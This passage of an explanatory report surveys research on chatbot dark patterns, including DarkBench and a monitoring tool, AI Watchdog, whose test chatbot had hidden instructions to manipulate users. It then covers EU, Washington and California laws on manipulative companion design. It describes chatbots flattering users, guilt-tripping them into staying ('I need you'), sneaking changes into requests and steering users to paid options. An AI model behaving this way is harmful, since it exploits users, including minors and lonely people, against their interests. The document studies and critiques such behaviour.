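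Joshi and colleagues describe 37 dark patterns that chatbots could use, in five areas: collecting data, misleading people, prolonging use, simulating a relationship and getting people to pay. They took the patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, and looked for examples in chatbots, so their report shows what can happen but not how often. They had not yet seen one of the patterns, making people pay to avoid losing something such as a companion's memories of them.

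The report classifies a behaviour as a dark pattern by its effect on the user, whether or not anyone intended it. This makes sense for a model that can produce a guilt trip nobody wrote, but it also includes some good behaviour. When a user asked about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the dimensions of the room. The report cites this as drawing out more data than people meant to share, though it accepts that such questions can be helpful. An interior decorator would ask the same thing. Whether the question is a dark pattern depends largely on what the company does with the answer, which the conversation doesn't show.

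The report also repeats De Freitas and colleagues' figure of 21% for replies that accuse the user of neglect. That is 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps.

### Measuring dark patterns across models

Reading 1,200 replies by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of behaviour:

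- Brand bias: favouring a particular company's products.
- User retention: encouraging the user to see the chatbot as a friend.
- Sycophancy: excessive agreement or flattery.
- Anthropomorphism: claiming human feelings, memories or experiences.
- Harmful generation: producing dangerous or misleading content.
- Sneaking: changing or adding to what the user asked for without making that clear.

They gave the prompts to 14 models and had other language models judge the replies. The judges found dark patterns in 48% of conversations on average, from 30% for the best model to 61% for the worst. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least, at 13%.

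The prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so 48% is not the rate in everyday use. The low figure for sycophancy depends heavily on how it is defined, as Cheng and colleagues found that models sided with their users far more often than people did. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that their own views may have shaped their choice of patterns and prompts, and warn that someone could use the benchmark to train a more manipulative model.

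The results also depend on which model is the judge. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had nine openly available models judge the same 90 chatbot turns, 30 of which followed instructions to use a dark pattern. The best judge agreed with the script on 92% of turns and the worst on 40%. The worst judge caught every dark pattern but also flagged 54 of the 60 harmless turns, so it would make almost any chatbot look manipulative.

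A benchmark of replies also can't show whether those replies affect anyone. MIT Media Lab's *ImpactBench* (2026) is meant to measure such effects, with 375 measures of physical, psychological and societal impact across 14 AI systems. It combines 18 sets of tests submitted by experts. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, most of whom work at the same laboratory, it simulates long conversations that put the system under pressure.

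Longer conversations are better for studying companions because a reply like "You're leaving already?" may be harmless once but harmful when repeated every night. But a simulated user can't lose sleep or stop seeing friends, so the results are only predictions about people. Researchers would have to follow real users for months to find out how accurate those predictions are.

### A second program that watches the chat

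Poonsiriwong and colleagues needed a judge for AI Watchdog, a tool they were building to warn users during a conversation. It puts a cartoon dog beside the chat window. The dog sleeps when nothing is happening, sits up during a conversation and barks when a separate program flags a possible dark pattern.

After each turn, that program receives only the text of the user's message and the chatbot's reply, with no information about the chatbot's training or its maker's incentives. It runs on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the best of the nine judges, and has definitions of five DarkBench categories, all except user retention. When it flags a turn, the dog displays the suspected category and a question prompting the user to reconsider the exchange. The dog does not change the reply or tell the user what to do.

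To test the tool, 150 people in the United States used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation about social media. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to use a dark pattern at ten points in 28 turns, and participants made a choice after each one. At one of these points, it praised one hotel warmly and described another in a single plain sentence, although the second was cheaper and had better ratings on Google. Participants could look up both hotels and flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

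There were 30 people in each of five groups:

| Group | Dark patterns flagged | Steered suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of one | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written response | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning significantly reduced acceptance compared with no help. In the hotel choice, half of the people without help picked the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. Requiring a written response brought no clear benefit, but it may not have done any harm either, because the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly.

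The hotel result is the most convincing, because one option was cheaper and better rated. In the other cases, accepting a suggestion is harder to interpret. People accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery, the highest rate for any pattern. But the experiment didn't test the same suggestions without flattery, so people may have accepted them just because they were good.

The warnings may also have made people wary of all suggestions. In the dismissable-warning group, the dog barked a warning about 13 times per person, including about four times on turns that were supposed to be harmless. Participants also made choices after harmless turns, but the paper doesn't report whether they rejected more of the suggestions in those turns. If they did, the tool had the same drawback as the hedges and highlights in earlier experiments, which led people to reject good answers along with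 bad ones.

Participants in the experiment didn't have to pay for the hotel, and the tool hasn't been tested on a companion app, where users may care about the chatbot and resent a dog that barks at it.

### Why noticing manipulation may not stop it

The dismissible warning changed people's choices, but they didn't flag more messages or report more manipulation afterwards. Most participants in every group flagged little or nothing, and 80% of all participants never flagged a dark pattern. People flagged claims of human experience more than any other pattern, at 14%, but still accepted 73% of the suggestions that came with them.

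Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise two shopping experiments with similar results. In one, by Salvi and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect. In the other, by Werner and colleagues, people who correctly said that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

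Part of the reason may be that noticing an influence doesn't give people what they need to resist it. Someone who realises that a chatbot is pushing one hotel still has to find out which hotel is better. If a chatbot says it has "one more thing" to share, a user may see that this is meant to keep them talking but still not know what the thing is, and the quickest way to find out is to ask. People can also stay polite even when they know there is nobody to offend.

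Susser and colleagues consider open guilt-tripping to be usually a failed attempt at manipulation, but whether it fails depends on its purpose. Jessie's "I need you" was obvious, and some people mocked it. It rarely changed anyone's mind about leaving, but it kept people about 26 seconds longer than a polite goodbye did. A company that judges its product by time spent and messages sent would have counted that as a success.

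Recognising the trick still has some value, because a person can then decide in advance to close the app after saying goodbye, or choose a different app. Recognition is less useful as the only defence when the message arrives.

### Who watches the watching program

A tool that changes people's choices without their noticing why could also mislead them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call their monitor a second layer of persuasion and want independent auditors to check both it and the chatbot. For example, a travel company could offer a monitor that warns users whenever a chatbot recommends a competitor's hotel, and users would have trouble telling this monitor from an impartial one.

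A company has little reason to warn people about its own most profitable replies, so having someone else run the monitor removes one conflict of interest, though the monitor's owner has interests too. Aircraft makers must show a regulator that their cockpit alerts work before the aircraft carries passengers, but a browser extension can reach the public without any such test. An auditor could run scripted conversations through the monitor, much as the researchers did, and publish how many dark patterns it missed and how often it flagged harmless replies.

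Privacy is another problem, because the monitor has to read every message. In a survey the paper cites, 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Participants who trusted AI more accepted somewhat more of the steered suggestions and reported less manipulation, so a company that used the monitor to read enough conversations might work out which users are easiest to steer.

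Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want the monitor to run on the user's own device. In their study, it ran on the researchers' server, partly because participants' computers might not have been able to run it. A smaller model could run on the user's device, but its judgments might be less accurate.

### The case for warmth

A companion app that never expressed affection would be easy to leave, but it might also lose much of its value to users. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier research that AI companions can reduce loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. In one of their studies, participants talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Someone alone in the evening may get real comfort from these conversations, even if no person is listening.

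A week is too short to show what a year of such evenings would do. Joshi and colleagues cite some research that found benefits for well-being and some that linked heavy use to more loneliness and isolation. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use, and distinguished people hooked on role-play, companionship or endless questions. Those accounts show that some people struggle to stop, but not how many, since people without a problem have little reason to post about one. Other researchers doubt that "addiction" is the right word, because they see too little evidence of serious harm to people's daily lives.

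Evidence on teenagers is especially limited, and De Freitas and colleagues call for research on them. A Pew survey cited in *Supplementary Report* (2026), a Virginia state document on companion chatbots, found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots of some kind.

A companion app can be warm and still accept that the user is leaving. The polite farewell in the first experiment wished people "a calm and peaceful day", and they left within seconds. A companion could also say that it will be there tomorrow, or mention a job interview the user is nervous about.

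A farewell becomes coercive when it makes leaving harder for no good reason, for instance by blaming the user for hurting the app when there is no evidence that it feels hurt. The subtler "one more thing" reply withholds the information the user needs to decide whether to stay. If the app has something useful to say, it can say it immediately, as in "Before you go, your alarm is still set for six," so that the user can read it and leave.

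Role-play complicates this, because some people want a jealous or possessive character and know that it is fiction. Joshi and colleagues suggest that companies make role-play and simulated emotion opt-in, and give every user a simple way to leave. Someone who has chosen a possessive character can then enjoy its protests, as long as a plain "Leave" button works the first time.

A companion app should simply accept a goodbye unless the user has been talking about suicide. In that case, it should ask whether they are safe and show them how to reach a person who can help. Some users tell these apps about mental health crises, and earlier research by De Freitas and colleagues found that the replies were often inadequate.

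## Laws against manipulative AI design

A companion app that pleads with an adult not to leave probably doesn't break the European Union's ban on manipulative AI. The ban, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, took effect on 2 February 2025. It sets several conditions and covers only designs that meet all of them, although other laws may still apply to designs that don't.

In February 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which explain the conditions with examples. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*, so a court could interpret the article differently.

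### What the ban requires

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only to systems that use "subliminal techniques", such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The Act defines none of these terms. The European Commission describes manipulative techniques as ones that aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or weakness. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

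The Commission says the ban on "purposefully" manipulative AI can apply even when nobody intends the manipulation, such as when a system learns manipulative behaviour from its training data or because the behaviour wins approval during training. However, a provider is not in breach if the behaviour is merely incidental and the provider took suitable precautions.

The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. This makes it broader than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires the influence to be hidden.

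The technique must also have the aim or result of "materially distorting the behaviour" of somebody by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. Suppose a chatbot hides that one hotel is cheaper than another. The user's decision is less informed, but her behaviour is distorted only if she would have picked the cheaper hotel had she known. Regulators only have to prove that this was likely, not that it happened to a particular person.

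Finally, the changed behaviour must cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission lists severity, duration, reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected as factors in judging whether harm is significant. Bruises and temporary discomfort are usually too minor.

The number of people affected also matters, but the harm to each person must still be significant. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a plea such as "I need you" kept people about 26 seconds longer than a polite farewell. Across a million goodbyes, that adds up to about 7,200 hours, even though each person loses less than half a minute.

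### Lawful persuasion and the duty to disclose an AI

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which can appeal to emotion as well as reason. According to the guidelines, a persuasive system is open about its aims and how it works, gives people accurate and relevant information, and leaves them free to judge that information. Even subliminal techniques can be acceptable in a language-learning app if users know about them and freely agree. But a shop that secretly reads customers' emotions and offers them expensive products when they are most likely to buy is manipulating them.

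The Commission adds that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion benefits both. Openness is a more useful test, because a seller usually gains from an honest advertisement too. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that advertising, including personalised advertising, is not manipulative in itself.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has separately required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A chatbot can meet this requirement and still flatter the user or promote a sponsor's product. The Commission acknowledges that a chatbot may manipulate people despite such a notice.

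### Flattery, guilt and paid recommendations

The table applies the conditions to three designs. These are readings of the guidelines, not court rulings.

| Condition | Flattery | Guilt-laden farewell | Hidden paid recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Possibly, if training rewarded it | Probably, because it exploits guilt | Probably, because it hides the payment |
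| Impaired and changed decision | Sometimes | Usually too small a change | Yes, if the user would have chosen differently |
| Significant harm likely | Rarely | Rarely | Only if the purchase is costly or dangerous |

Cheng and colleagues found that flattery can make people less likely to apologise after a dispute. Not apologising could end a friendship, but a regulator would struggle to show that this was likely or that the harm was significant. The regulator would have a much stronger case if a chatbot praised someone with an eating disorder for not eating.

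The EU's ban on manipulative AI was already in effect when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users in April 2025, although EU countries had until August to name the authorities that would enforce it. OpenAI could have argued that the flattery was incidental, but that defence depends on the company having taken precautions, and its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

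The guidelines give two examples showing that whether the ban covers a companion app depends on the harm it is likely to cause. The ban may cover an app that makes users emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of suicidal behaviour. It does not cover an app that uses human-like features to keep people more engaged, if serious harm or unhealthy dependency is unlikely. The same guilt-inducing farewell message could therefore be legal in one app and illegal in another.

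Article 5(1)(b) gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision, since children may be less able to make one. The Commission does not count loneliness as a specific social situation, so a lonely adult would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

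Whether a paid recommendation causes significant harm depends partly on how much money the user loses. Suppose a chatbot recommends a €180 hotel because the hotel paid for the mention, when a better one costs €140. Losing €40 is unlikely to count as significant harm, but losing one's savings to a fraudulent investment would.

Most people in Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment did not notice this kind of steering, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference to its effect. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, recommends requiring chatbots to disclose paid content. A label would make the payment public, but judging by the experiment, it might not change what people buy.

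EU consumer law fits the hotel better. It prohibits misleading business practices likely to make an average consumer take a decision they otherwise would not have, and it doesn't require the harm to be significant. The Digital Services Act also bans dark patterns on online platforms. However, *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report for Europe's main consumer organisation, BEUC, identifies gaps in how EU law protects users of AI companions. The report included tests of Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI.

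The AI Act's penalties help explain its high threshold. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites these fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

### Rules that target particular designs

Washington State, California and the EU have taken a different approach to chatbots that form relationships with users. Their rules do not require a regulator to show that significant harm is likely:

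| | Operative words | Whom the quoted rule protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, HB 2225 | "manipulative engagement techniques" | Minors | Signed 24 March 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 243 | "may not be suitable for some minors" | Minors, through a warning | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | "likely to create emotional dependencies" | Minors | Proposed 17 September 2026, not yet law |

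Washington's law is the most specific. The version that the state House passed, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), lists eight techniques that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, including imitating a romantic partner and encouraging minors to keep secrets from their parents. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes the same general ban from the signed bill.

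The list covers flattery, which it describes as "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". A company could argue that it never designed its chatbot's praise to do this, but that defense would be weaker under the AI Act, where an effect is enough. The wording on farewells is stricter because it covers "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to leave, whether or not anyone designed the reply for that purpose.

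The "one more thing" reply, which kept people longest in the farewell experiments, expresses none of those feelings. A separate item on statements "designed to discourage taking breaks" might cover it. The list would not cover the paid hotel recommendation, because it includes requests for money only when the chatbot presents the spending as necessary to maintain the relationship.

These design rules apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors. The operator must tell adult users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human. For minors, it must repeat this reminder every hour.

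People can sue under Washington's law for their actual losses, and a court may increase those damages up to threefold, subject to a $25,000 cap, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. A family that sued over a $20 virtual gift could recover at most $60 in damages, which is unlikely to worry a large company unless many families sue.

California's law has no comparable ban on manipulative engagement techniques, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). It requires operators to warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors and, every three hours, to remind users they know are minors to take a break. ABA Journal adds that operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and that people can sue over violations. But a chatbot could flatter users, make them feel guilty for leaving, or make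 paid recommendations and still comply.

The proposed EU KIDS Act would cover flattery and farewells if they simulate a relationship in a way likely to make a child dependent. It would also bar chatbots, by default, from using information from a minor's earlier conversations. Zarkos (2026) notes in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* that the proposal does not ban human-like behaviour or an emotional tone in itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must still approve the proposal and may change it. Companies that broke the final law could be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*.

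### Are the terms too vague?

Companies may not know where praise becomes "excessive" or attachment becomes "dependency". Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected to the bill's vague definitions and called for objective, testable requirements based on concrete product features. Zarkos likewise thinks regulators will have to work out how to measure "likely" and "emotional dependency".

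The objection is weaker against the rule on farewells. An inspector could send a chatbot several hundred goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count the replies that express guilt or loneliness. People would disagree about some replies, but they would agree that "Please don't leave, I need you!" counts.

A precise list has the opposite weakness, because it can miss something important. Pincus, in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, told legislators that the list omitted the most powerful technique, which is chatbots referring to themselves as "I". Banning that would affect almost every chatbot and might rule out "I'm not sure", which reduced overreliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

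Technical standards could fill in some of the detail. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) recommends a standard that the engineering organisation IEEE published in June 2026, with 29 recommendations on systems that imitate empathy. They include explaining at the start that the system does not feel anything and watching for early signs of dependency. McStay chaired the group that wrote the standard, so he is not a neutral judge of it. The standard has no legal force unless regulators adopt it.

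### Harm that builds up slowly

In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises to always be there. Each message may be harmless, but after months of them the child may turn to the chatbot instead of other people.

Zarkos describes an experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang (2026) with 284 pairs of adolescents and parents. The adolescents felt closer to a chatbot that wrote in a relational style than to one that was more open about being an AI, and they trusted it more. Those who preferred the relational style also tended to report more stress and poorer family relationships. But a short experiment like this can't show whether chatbots caused these problems or whether the adolescents would become dependent on chatbots.

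Even a long trial before release could miss a rare harm. If one teenager in 200 became seriously dependent within six months, a six-month trial with 100 teenagers would have a 61% chance of finding no cases (0.995^100). This is a good reason to require providers to keep monitoring for harm after release, as the KIDS Act would. But the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises, whose companion apps can also cause dependency.

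Article 5 of the AI Act can also apply to harm that develops slowly. The Commission recognises that psychological harm may accumulate, and says the ban does not depend on when the harm appears. A regulator would still need evidence that the design was likely to cause that harm.

The limit on memory could reduce dependency, but if a child mentioned suicidal thoughts last night, a chatbot without access to that conversation may miss a warning sign today. The proposal therefore allows providers to use earlier conversations when necessary for safety.

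### Free expression and access

A law that limits what a chatbot may say to a user can be criticized as a restriction on speech. In the United States, the First Amendment makes this objection serious, particularly for rules about fictional characters or romance. ITIF advises policymakers not to restrict content, impose time limits or "scapegoat sycophancy".

Washington can argue that it is regulating how a business treats children, not which opinions a chatbot may express. For example, a ban on messages that make a child feel guilty for leaving does not restrict which subjects a chatbot can discuss. The argument is weaker for the rule against romantic bonds, which could affect a teenager's interactive love story. US courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death said she was not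 prepared to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage of the case.

ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that banning minors from AI companions would stop them from using chatbots for legitimate purposes and force companies to check users' ages. It favours parental controls instead. Design rules are less restrictive than a ban because a child can keep using the chatbot once the company has removed the prohibited behaviour. But if the rules protect only minors, companies must still identify minors or apply the rules to everyone.

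### Which chatbots count as companions?

ITIF also objects that companion bans often end up covering general chatbots, but McStay's research suggests that they should. In his 2025 survey of 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions, 78% said they used ChatGPT as a companion. About 5% gave romance or sex as a reason, far fewer than gave advice. A law that covered only apps marketed as virtual partners would therefore miss most of the use he found.

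Washington's definition depends on whether a system gives human-like responses and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A general chatbot with memory could easily meet it. California's definition covers systems capable of "meeting a user's social needs". Because both definitions depend on what the product can do, a company can't avoid them just by calling its chatbot an assistant.

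The KIDS Act avoids much of the argument over what counts as a companion by imposing the same duties on companions and "general conversational chatbots". It excludes systems limited to specialised functions, such as certain customer-service bots. The broad definition means that a homework assistant that expresses no attachment to its users could have to meet rules written mainly for companions.

### Enforcement and proof of safety before release

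No published decision seems to have applied Article 5(1)(a) to a chatbot yet. Washington's law cannot produce a case until it takes effect in January 2027. Zarkos's enforcement example is from April 2025, when Italy's data protection authority ruled against Replika under privacy law. The authority examined Replika's transparency, its legal basis for using personal data and its weak age checks. Regulators could therefore already act against a companion app, but the decision doesn't show how they would judge a manipulative farewell.

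The KIDS Act comes closest to requiring proof of safe design before release. Before putting a chatbot on the market, providers would have to test for risks to minors' health, safety and emotional development, and add safeguards. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the proposal reverses the burden of proof so that platforms must show they are safe by design, according to Novinata.bg's *Европейската комисия предложи законодателство за защита на децата онлайн*. But providers would run the tests themselves, whereas an aircraft maker must satisfy a regulator before its cockpit alerts enter service.

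The other laws require less before release. The European Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before they launch a system. Washington requires a companion chatbot to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts before it can operate, but having this procedure does not prove that the rest of the design is safe.

None of these laws requires a chatbot to state how confident it is in an answer. The Commission's guidelines say that a system that incidentally makes things up may fall outside the ban on deception if its provider has told users about its limitations and added safeguards. This does not extend to systems intended for or used in sensitive areas such as health, where serious harm is likely. It is unclear how that would apply to a general chatbot when a user asks it about their medication.
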